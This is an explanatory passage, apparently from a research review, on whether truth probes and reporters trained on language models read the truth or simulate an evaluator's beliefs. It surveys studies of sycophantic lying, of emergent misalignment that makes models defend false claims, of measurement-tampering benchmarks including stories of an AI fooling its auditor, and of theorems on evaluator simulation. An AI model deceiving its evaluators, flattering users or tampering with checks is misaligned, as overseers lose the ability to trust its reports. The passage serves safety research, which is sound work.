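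Differences in style may also partly explain the 95.2%. The instructions for writing believed falsehoods specified superseded theories and outdated medicine, while those for rejected falsehoods specified invented historical claims and errors already debunked at the time. Strict rules on length and phrasing applied to both, but "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" still sounds like an old theory, and a probe might detect that rather than who believed it.

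In their main experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. If the truth probe tracked whatever the current speaker would say, it should give Darwin's mistakes high scores when the model plays Darwin. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1. After they fine-tuned Llama on 300 in-character answers, it identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the scores for falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05. On Qwen, these scores rose by 0.04.

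The original probe's raw scores changed more. Role-play lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but the scores of falsehoods the character believes fell less than those of falsehoods the character rejects. This difference was 0.88 when the researchers prompted Llama with 32 biographical facts about the character, 0.67 when the facts were about the other characters, and 0.33 to 0.36 when they were neutral encyclopaedia facts. So only part of the effect comes from the particular character's beliefs.

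*Emergent misalignment* had a larger effect. This is the name for what happens when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. After training on bad medical advice, Llama's truth scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Those for neutral false statements rose by 0.01. The models also differed in how they acted on false claims:

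| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Rise in truth score | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons as if the claim were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows involve different falsehoods, so they are not a clean comparison. The misaligned models also defended false claims about neutral subjects, which suggests general resistance to correction as much as changed beliefs. A more thorough form of character training, which uses a written account of the character's worldview, produced results in between. After this training, Llama defended the character's mistakes 62% of the time, and the gap in truth score between believed and rejected falsehoods grew by 0.20 at layer 56. The paper reports 0.124 for layer 30 but calls it a rise in one place and a gap in another, so it is unclear how it compares with the 0.05.

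Training on bad medical advice also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 after training on the in-character answers. Scoring atrocity denial with the original probe made the rise larger, 0.48 instead of 0.29, so the rise was not an artefact of the rotation. Anyone comparing a model before and after training on human feedback should therefore retrain the truth probe and report results from both the original and retrained probes.

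All of this uses an era's beliefs as a loose proxy for an evaluator's. A model can learn from books that Victorians believed in the aether without modeling what any Victorian could see. A direction for "people once believed this" might therefore be useless for predicting whether a reviewer will approve a program that passes three weak tests. Other researchers have trained probes on the beliefs of characters in stories, who form their beliefs from what they witness.

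### Where factual truth probes fail

A harder test for probes is a dataset in which someone in the conversation believes or wants something false. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, everyday facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but on two sets of lies the probes had AUROCs of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

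They built the *sycophantic lying* set from multiple-choice science questions:

1. They asked the model a question with no extra context and took its answer as its belief.
2. They asked again, after a short biography in which the user claimed to be, for example, a professor of physics at Stanford and said which answer they believed.
3. They kept cases in which the model dropped its own answer for the user's. This happened 8.5% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B.
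4. They paired each one with a case in which the same user favoured the model's original answer and the model gave it.

In both halves of each pair, the model therefore gives the answer the user believes, but that answer matches the one the model gave on its own in only one half. In the terms of the crossed design, the set compares believed truths with believed falsehoods, where "truth" means the model's own earlier view. A probe that read only the user's belief would score exactly 0.5 on this set, so the result of 0.55 is what we would see if the "truth" probes had mostly learned to read agreement with the user.

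A more innocent explanation is that the model's belief changes when a physics professor favours another answer, in which case it is not lying and the probe has no difference in belief to detect. The researchers limited this by keeping only answers the model had been confident in or, alternatively, only those it had got right, and the results were similar. But even a confident model can be right to defer to an expert. Probes trained on the sycophancy set itself distinguished the two halves almost perfectly, so the activations do differ, but that difference might only reflect a conflict between the model's own answer and the user's.

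The gap between factual truth and sycophancy was smaller in *base models*, which have only been trained to predict text. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 0.74 and 0.59. Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. This is some evidence that the training that turns a base model into an assistant changes how it encodes answers that please the user, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of that training is responsible.

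For the *expectation-inverted* set, the researchers used the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and supplied true and false statements as the model's replies. Because the user expects falsehoods, the true statements are labelled as lies. A probe for literal truth should therefore rank every pair in the wrong order and score near 0, and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The factual probes scored in between, which suggests that the instruction disturbs the direction they read.

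Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together, and it did well on every one. They take this as evidence that the model has a general truth direction, alongside others that work only for particular domains. The expectation-inverted labels make that interpretation doubtful. To do well on every set, the probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary prompts and below them when the model is told to be dishonest, so it can't be reading literal truth. It is better described as reading whether a statement fits what the situation calls for, which is uncomfortably close to what a human simulator reports.

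### Likely text and the style of misconceptions

People write down what they believe, so falsehoods that people believe appear in a model's training text far more often than falsehoods they reject. A probe for the evaluator's belief might therefore only detect text to which the model assigns a high probability.

Marks and Tegmark tested the same worry about truth, that a probe for it might only detect likely text. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text to distinguish those ending with the word the model considered most likely from those ending with its hundredth most likely word. These probes did better than guessing on some of the true-or-false datasets but poorly overall. They were worst on negated statements, where the likelier text tends to be false, and on number comparisons, where likelihood and truth are nearly unrelated. So their truth direction was not just a likelihood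 direction. This result doesn't rule out the problem for a belief probe, because belief correlates with likelihood much more closely than truth does.

The standard control is to record the probability the model assigns to each statement, fit a linear regression that predicts the probe's score from that probability and the statement's length, and compute the AUROC on the residuals. If a claim is common in the training text because people believe it, subtracting the effect of likelihood also subtracts part of the belief feature. A probe that fails the control may therefore still have been reading belief, although passing it is good evidence that the probe does.

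Misconceptions also have a recognisable style. They tend to be short, tidy and a little surprising, and they concern a few favourite subjects. One remedy is to write all four kinds of statement from the same template:

| | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| True | Camels store food in their stomachs | Camels store fat in their humps |
| False | Camels store water in their humps | Camels store sand in their humps |

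It also helps to train a classifier on the words alone and see how well it sorts statements into the four cells. If it does as well as the belief probe on new topics, wording alone can explain the probe's result. Hidden-evidence cases avoid most of this problem, but the surrounding story still differs between cells, so the same statement can be a more likely continuation in one cell than in another.

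### The model's own judgment

The model's own mistakes are a further confound, because a probe that perfectly reads what the model believes will repeat them.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) crossed whether an answer was correct with whether the model judged it correct, in order to separate the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem and each question about film actors eight times. For each question, Lu took one right answer and one wrong answer, and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept only the questions where the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" for both answers. Lu recorded the activations at the end of the answer, before the model saw the question about its correctness.

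Correctness and the model's self-judgment have opposite labels on wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected, just as truth and belief do on diverging cases. These answers therefore help show which of the two a direction follows. Lu computed a direction from the correctness labels alone in one subject, mathematics or films, by subtracting the average activations of wrong answers from those of right ones, and applied it to the other subject. For all four models and both subjects, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43. It followed the model's judgment on these answers, even though it was built from correctness labels.

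He also built a separate direction for each property, holding the other constant. Adding their AUROCs applies the check from earlier in this section:

| Model | Direction from → tested on | Self-judgment | Correctness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.67 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.82 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
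| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.93 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.78 | 0.44 | 1.22 |

Seven of the eight sums are within 0.1 of 1, and the correctness AUROC is below 0.5 even in the eighth. The two directions behave as if they measured a single score, and there is no sign of a separate encoding of correctness that transfers between the two subjects. Self-judgment remained the property that transferred even after Lu removed the effects of answer length and likelihood.

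A model that confidently endorses a wrong answer has no correct belief for a probe to find, so a truth probe has not failed if it misses the right answer. But mistakes the model shares with the evaluator distort probe scores just as they distort answers. Suppose the model shares the evaluator's mistake on 60% of the cases where the truth and the evaluator's belief diverge. A probe that reads the model's own belief perfectly would then have an AUROC of 0.4 for truth and 0.6 for the evaluator's belief, and would look like a mediocre detector of the latter.

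Researchers can untangle the three with cases like these:

| A true statement that... | Evaluator | Model |
|---|---|---|
| the model knows and the evaluator doesn't | Disbelieves | Believes |
| both get wrong | Disbelieves | Disbelieves |
| only the model gets wrong | Believes | Disbelieves |

A probe for the model's own belief should give high scores only in the first row, and a probe for the evaluator's belief only in the last. A probe for the truth would give high scores in all three, but we have no reason to expect one to exist where the model doesn't know the truth. For false statements, the beliefs and expected scores in each row are reversed.

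Sorting cases this way depends on knowing what the model believes when the probe reads its activations. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that a model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City, but answer Chicago when asked separately where she was born. When three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters continued writing after such answers, they took back between 1.5% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

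Yang and Jia then applied a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers from ordinary quiz datasets. Its score predicted poorly whether these answers were correct, but predicted much better whether the model would take them back. The probe apparently read a momentary belief, formed while the model was writing, that could contradict the model's answer when asked directly. A filter based on questioning the model in a fresh conversation would therefore count Clinton's birthplace as something the model knows, and the probe would be marked wrong for missing it. Lu instead asked immediately after the statement, in the same conversation, which gives a label closer to what the probe can read.

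## Which of the two a reporter learns when its training labels fit both

Even when a model encodes both the truth and the evaluator's belief, a reporter trained on it can give the evaluator's belief instead of the truth. Labels that fit both don't determine which one the reporter learns, so the result depends on the network and the training procedure. Researchers test this by training a reporter on such labels and scoring it on cases where the two differ.

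### How to run the test

1. Collect training cases on which truth and belief agree. To imitate realistic labelling, make a second training set that also includes some diverging cases with the evaluator's mistaken labels.
2. Train a reporter on each set, either as a probe on the activations or by fine-tuning the whole model.
3. Score both reporters against the truth on new diverging cases.
4. Train another reporter on true labels for both kinds of case and score it the same way, as a ceiling for the others.

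A score near the ceiling suggests a direct reporter, and a score near zero suggests a human simulator. A score around 50% could mean that the reporter mixes truth with human belief or that it fails on unfamiliar inputs. Equally unfamiliar cases where truth and belief agree help distinguish these explanations, because a reporter that mixes truth and belief will still get those cases right.

When the training labels fit both properties, a probe can learn whichever one the network encodes more strongly, even if its trainers wanted the other. In the two-number layer from the vault example, suppose the truth activation is ±*a* and the belief activation is ±*b*. When truth and belief agree, the activations are (a, b) or (−a, −b), and a linear probe with a penalty on large weights will set its weights in proportion to (a, b). A disbelieved truth has activations (a, −b), so its score is proportional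 to a² − b². If a = 2 and b = 1, the score is positive and the probe reports the truth, but if a = 1 and b = 2, the score is negative and the probe reports the evaluator's belief.

Label errors make this worse. If the training set also contains one believed falsehood with activations (−a, b) and the label "true", a probe can fit that label only if belief contributes more to its score than truth does. It will then give the evaluator's belief on every diverging case. A strong enough penalty on the weights could keep the probe from fitting a single error, but the training loss from not fitting such errors grows with their number.

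### Two theorems about feedback on answers

The 2026 impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers both versions of the test. In their code-checking example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the labels. People then use the model on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Even if every training label was right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it.

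In the formal version, the model earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. A model is *robustly capable* if it would earn the highest possible expected reward under every change to its environment. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, given everything the model can see, its most likely verdict on some training question differs from the most likely truth.

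Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator. Suppose the engineer misses 80% of the bugs that appear only with very large numbers, and the model can recognise these bugs. When the code has one, answering "correct" gets an average reward of 0.8 and answering "incorrect" gets 0.2. A model that maximises reward will therefore answer "correct" even when it recognises the bug.

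The condition is demanding. If the engineer misses only 30% of these bugs, "incorrect" scores 0.7 and the honest answer is still the best one. The labels contain many errors, but these are learnable in the theorem's sense only if another feature available to the model, such as the length of the code, predicts which bugs the engineer will miss. Random mistakes therefore do much less damage than consistent ones.

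Theorem 5.2 states that if an evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable models may produce the simulator. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. The same answers are best for both goals in training, so a model that always tries to match the evaluator earns full reward there and is dishonest only on code that would fool the engineer.

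The word "may" matters here because the theorem gives no probability. The result also depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If developers could show that gradient descent reliably produced the honest model, for example because honesty was the simpler rule, the theorem would not apply. It is best read as a claim that good training labels are not enough, and that anyone who expects honesty has to give a further reason.

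Friedl and colleagues also make several simplifying assumptions:

- The model's picture of the world has the same variables as the real environment, and each question clearly names one of them. This sets aside the problem of translating a network's concepts into human ones.
- The model observes its inputs correctly and gives a single best guess instead of a probability.
- The evaluator understands how the world works and errs only because some facts are hidden.
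- For Theorem 5.1, there is one answer and one reward, the best answer depends on the state of the environment, and the answer influences nothing else that affects the reward. Even then, the theorem holds for "almost all" such environments.

The last assumption excludes a model that talks its judges round, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Theorem 5.2 does not need it.

The theorems do not cover methods that inspect a network's internals, because the proofs compare models only by their answers. Two models that give the same answers in training earn the same reward, even if they work differently inside. A training strategy that also examined activations could penalise one and keep the other. Friedl and colleagues limit their result to strategies that depend only on behaviour, and suggest feedback from interpretability methods as future work.

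Such methods can still fail despite this exemption, because the engineer's labels don't determine whether a probe fitted to them learns what is true or what a human evaluator would believe. Inspecting internals helps only if it adds something the labels don't contain.

### Do strong models copy their supervisor's mistakes?

Which of the two a reporter learns in practice is an empirical question. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models much weaker than those of 2026, so their designs are now more useful than their exact numbers.

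In the largest study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the fallible human. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, let it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels to get a ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

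PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0.

The students were base models from the GPT-4 family. They almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
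|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

The poor result on chatbot replies is the most worrying, because RLHF relies on this prediction.

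PGR does not directly measure whether students copy their supervisors' mistakes, so Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor agreed. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. For example, if the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must agree with at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes, because agreeing with every correct answer accounts for only 70 of the 80 points.

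On yes-or-no questions, a student that gets an item wrong for its own reasons will still match the supervisor if the supervisor also got it wrong. We can estimate how often this happens from a student trained on true labels. If that student is wrong on 20% of the items the supervisor got wrong, and the student trained on weak labels is wrong on 35% of them, we can attribute only about 15 percentage points to imitation.

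Two other findings suggest that the student does imitate its supervisor's mistakes, but only to a limited extent. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. The student apparently learned the task before it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students also agreed with those mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

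Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the term rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is true, so if a student represented human opinion more clearly than the facts, it could make the student more confident in human opinion.

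This is a serious gap in the analogy, which the researchers acknowledge and call "imitation saliency". A model trained on human text has learned a great deal about what people believe, but it has had little reason to learn how a particular small model goes wrong. In the two-number layer, *b* is small for the small model's errors and may be large for human ones. Consistent with this, students in the study's early experiments did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. The success on language tasks is therefore weak evidence that students would also resist human misconceptions.

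Later work has mostly explained these results without closing the gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also recommends against training for too long, because the student then fits the supervisor's mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* hypothesizes that students correct errors that would complicate an otherwise simple rule, and keep errors that are themselves simple rules, such as "agree with the user". If that is right, the remaining errors are the consistent blind spots that Theorem 5.1 is about.

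### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) imitates the vault more closely, with sensors in place of the human viewer. It introduces four datasets in which each case has several yes-or-no measurements of whether something happened. In the *trusted* part of each dataset, all the measurements match the truth. In the *untrusted* part, they sometimes all read "yes" although the answer is no. Researchers may train on both parts, but they see the true answer only for the trusted part.

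One dataset expresses the diamond example as short Python programs. A list called a vault starts with a Diamond object in it, and lines of code by a "protector" and a "robber" then change the list. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one tampering case, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other lines overwrite the functions that report shine and print the description, so all three checks pass. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted programs are successful tampering.

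The other datasets use stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may fool its auditor, texts that a model edits under certain conditions, and functions that pass all their visible tests but may be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Roger and colleagues score a reporter by its AUROC for real successes against fake ones, among cases where the measurements all read "yes". A reporter that only predicts the measurements cannot tell the two apart and scores about 0.5. They compared simple training on trusted cases with several techniques that use the untrusted data:

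- *Evidence of tampering.* In some untrusted cases the measurements disagree, which suggests that something fooled only some of them. A probe learns to recognise those cases, and the researchers then apply it to cases where all the measurements read "yes".
- *Dirtiness.* A probe learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted apparent ones, in the hope that fakes look less like trusted cases than real successes do.
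- *Concept erasure.* The researchers remove the direction that encodes "all measurements read yes" and then train a probe for success on the trusted cases.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The researchers leave out untrusted cases with a negative measurement when they train the model to predict whether all measurements read "yes", so that it has less reason to base that prediction on signs of tampering.

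All four beat the simple methods on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on true labels. Its text describes them as well short of that probe, while its summary table shows them close to it. On the stories, the evidence probe did best but stayed far from the nearly perfect ceiling. It also beat the simple methods on the edited texts. On the functions, no technique did much better than simple training, but there may have been little knowledge to elicit, because the models were poor at predicting the tests and at recognising correct functions even after training on true labels.

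The most instructive failure was on the stories, where probes trained only on trusted stories scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rank successful deception above real profit. Neither a direct reporter nor a simulator of the auditor would do that. The probes must have picked up some other property that correlated with success in the trusted stories and with fakery in the untrusted ones. With real data, many rules besides truth and the evaluator's belief may fit the labels.

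The score can also be too high because it compares believed truths only with believed falsehoods. It includes no disbelieved truths, since a real success in these datasets almost always produces positive measurements. A reporter that adds truth and belief together would rank every real success above every fake and score 1.

### Quirky models

On the function dataset, it was unclear whether the reporter had failed or the model had never known the answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training the knowledge into their models. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". They fine-tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave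 96 quirky models.

Bob's errors follow simple rules. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. He judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich. He calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the right answer, then tested them on Bob's prompts, scoring them on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. A probe that had learned to read the right answer should still give it on Bob's prompts, while one that had learned to read the model's output should give Bob's errors.

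Probes on the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that read Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on true answers to Alice's hard questions. By the researchers' calculation, it recovered 75% of the gap.

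Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output rather than the truth, which makes sense if the network computes the true answer first and applies Bob's rule afterwards. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer that captured at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance on the training contexts. For example, if the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, they would choose the first layer to reach 0.88. This method needs no labels from Bob's prompts, so people could also use it where they have no true answers.

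"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" also tests a way to detect untrustworthy answers without deciding what the right answer is. The method records the probes' outputs at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flags any new question whose pattern of outputs is unusual by comparison. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. It seems to detect more than the name "Bob", since the name appears in all the datasets but detection was clearly worse on the three where the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob.

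How the models were trained limits what the experiment can show. The fine-tuning data included the correct answers, so training directly encouraged each model to keep computing the truth alongside Bob's rule, and the name determined which it should output. Ordinary human feedback has no "Alice" who labels the hard questions correctly. A model trained only on the labels of someone like Bob might keep its knowledge of the truth, lose it, or never develop it. Recovering a separation that researchers trained into a model does not show which of these would happen.

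The light fine-tuning may also have helped, since the small adjustment most of the models received to their weights could leave the original computation of the answer intact and change only what follows. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap rather than 76%, averaged over all the models except the largest. That drop is modest, but it doesn't show what much longer training would do.

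The ambiguity in this experiment is also easier to resolve than the one in the vault example. Alice's training examples include questions that Bob would get wrong, so their labels rule out a probe for Bob's opinion. The only remaining ambiguity is whether the probe reads the truth or the model's upcoming output. To test the original problem, researchers would have to train the probe only on questions where Alice and Bob agree, then see which of them it follows when they differ.

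### Does the probe beat reading the answer?

A reporter is useful only if it reveals more than the model's own answer does, and that answer contains more information than the word the model prints. Before a model writes "yes" or "no", it gives each word a score, called a *logit*. The difference between the two scores shows which word the model favors and how strongly.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this with 1,200 logic problems, each with some premises and a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions are valid, and the rest are invalid but differ from a valid one by a single change. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures it had not seen in training.

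Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the logits. Without any probe, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887), but it was above zero for all of them, so the model always printed "yes". Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9, a value fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mainly because it moved the logit differences back to around zero.

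In larger models, the probe added almost nothing:

| Model | Accuracy of printed answers | AUROC of logit difference | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's lower accuracy came mostly from 113 responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no", so it doesn't mean that the model had less knowledge.

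Logical validity explains only part of the probe's success. A probe on activations from prompts without the premises still reached 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe on the full problem reached 0.915. On these items, the full-problem probe must have used some information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

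Villuri and colleagues compare the logit difference with a probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's printed answers may be uninformative. If the logit difference ranks the cases well, the knowledge is in the output but the cut-off is wrong. If the logit difference is uninformative but a probe does well, the model encodes something that is not reflected in its output. If both do badly, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover. They found that both did badly when the smallest model had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, where the logit difference had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581.

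A test of truth against the evaluator's belief should use the logit difference on the same diverging cases as its baseline. A model that answers as a human simulator will rank these cases backwards, with an AUROC near 0 for truth, and changing the cut-off will not correct the ranking. If a truth probe scores near 1 on the same cases, it has found something that the model's answer does not reveal. Probes on the quirky models meet this standard in Bob's prompts, where they give the right answer and the output does not, but only because the researchers trained the models to answer those prompts wrongly.

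Published claims about hidden knowledge often lack such a baseline. When Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4B model, with labels from two AI judges, the text features reached 0.95 to 0.97 when tested on new structures, and the probes 0.82 to 0.84. The experiments use artificial English tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and no evaluator rewarded the models for a mistaken belief, so they don't show that the gap between logits and probes would stay small in a model trained on human approval.

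### Telling the model how good the oversight is

All the methods so far accept the labels and rely on the reporter to generalise well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the 2026 study whose arithmetic experiment was described earlier, changes what the labels mean. Each training prompt describes the evaluator who provided the feedback, including their weaknesses. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. The model may still learn to simulate evaluators, but people can then ask it to simulate one who makes no mistakes.

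In the study's other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing with a strong or moderate slant, either progressive or conservative. One version of the training data named the slant in each prompt, one had no labels, and one had shuffled labels. They then asked each model to write on new topics from opposing perspectives, with the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated how even-handed the pairs of responses were:

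| Training | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted text | 82.0% |

The correct labels therefore prevented a little under half of the damage from the slanted data. The judge and the model that wrote the training texts belong to the same family, which may have influenced the ratings.

Neither experiment required knowledge that the evaluators lacked. The original model could already write even-handedly, and anyone can check a one-digit sum. In the code-checking example, the prompt would have to request the verdict of an engineer who misses nothing, which the model could interpret as either the truth or the verdict of the best engineer it has read about. Both interpretations fit any training data labelled by real engineers, so Theorem 5.2 still applies unless something about the training favours the truth.

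## Telling the two features apart without truth labels

Nearly every test so far needs someone who knows the truth, at least to find the cases where the evaluator is wrong. Nobody can do this for questions that a model can answer and people can't, so researchers have to recognise the truth feature by its other properties, such as logical consistency or confidence. But a feature for the evaluator's belief may have most of the same properties.

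### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known label-free method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, call it contrast-consistent search. It has five steps:

1. *Make contrast pairs.* Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, but nobody has to say which.
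2. *Record the activations* at the end of both versions.
3. *Normalise.* Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the one between the words "yes" and "no".
4. *Train a linear probe* that turns activations into the probability that a statement is true, choosing the weights that minimise two losses.
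5. *Answer the question.* Average the probability of the "yes" version with one minus the probability of the "no" version, and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

If the probe gives the "yes" version a probability of p₊ and the "no" version p₋, the losses are

consistency loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p₊ and p₋]².

Suppose p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The probability of "yes" is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. Each loss penalizes a trivial way of minimizing the other. A probe that gives every statement 0.5 has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, and one that gives every statement 0 has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1.

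Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gave 0.3 to "yes" and 0.8 to "no" would also have a total loss of 0.10. Burns and colleagues graded both readings against the right answers and kept the better one, so the method could not score below 50%, and their evaluation relied partly on labels. They point out that conjunctions could, in principle, show which end means "true". Joining one statement from each side with "and" produces a false statement, so the side the probe assigns it to is the false one.

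Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for a bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the drop may have been caused by the unfamiliar prompt rather than the false answers in it.

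### Why human belief passes the same test

To see how the method treats the hacked camera of the vault example, add a third activation to the two-number layer. The activations are now the answer word, the truth of the completed statement and the viewer's belief in it. "Is the diamond there? Yes" gives (1, −1, 1), because the statement is false but the viewer believes it. "Is the diamond there? No" gives (−1, 1, −1). If "yes" and "no" are equally common as true answers and as viewers' answers, normalisation changes the first activation to 0 and leaves the others alone. Three probes then give these results:

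| Probe | Weights | p₊ | p₋ | Answer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (0, 4, 0) | 0.02 | 0.98 | No | 0.0003 |
| Viewer's belief | (0, 0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.0003 |
| Even blend | (0, 2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Undecided | 0.25 |

The losses penalise an even blend of truth and belief, which is an advantage over training with labels only on cases where the two agree. Researchers can include hacked cameras in the training set without knowing which ones are hacked. But Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to the method implies that a truth probe and a belief probe would have exactly the same loss, except that the belief probe would do worse where people contradict themselves or have no opinion.

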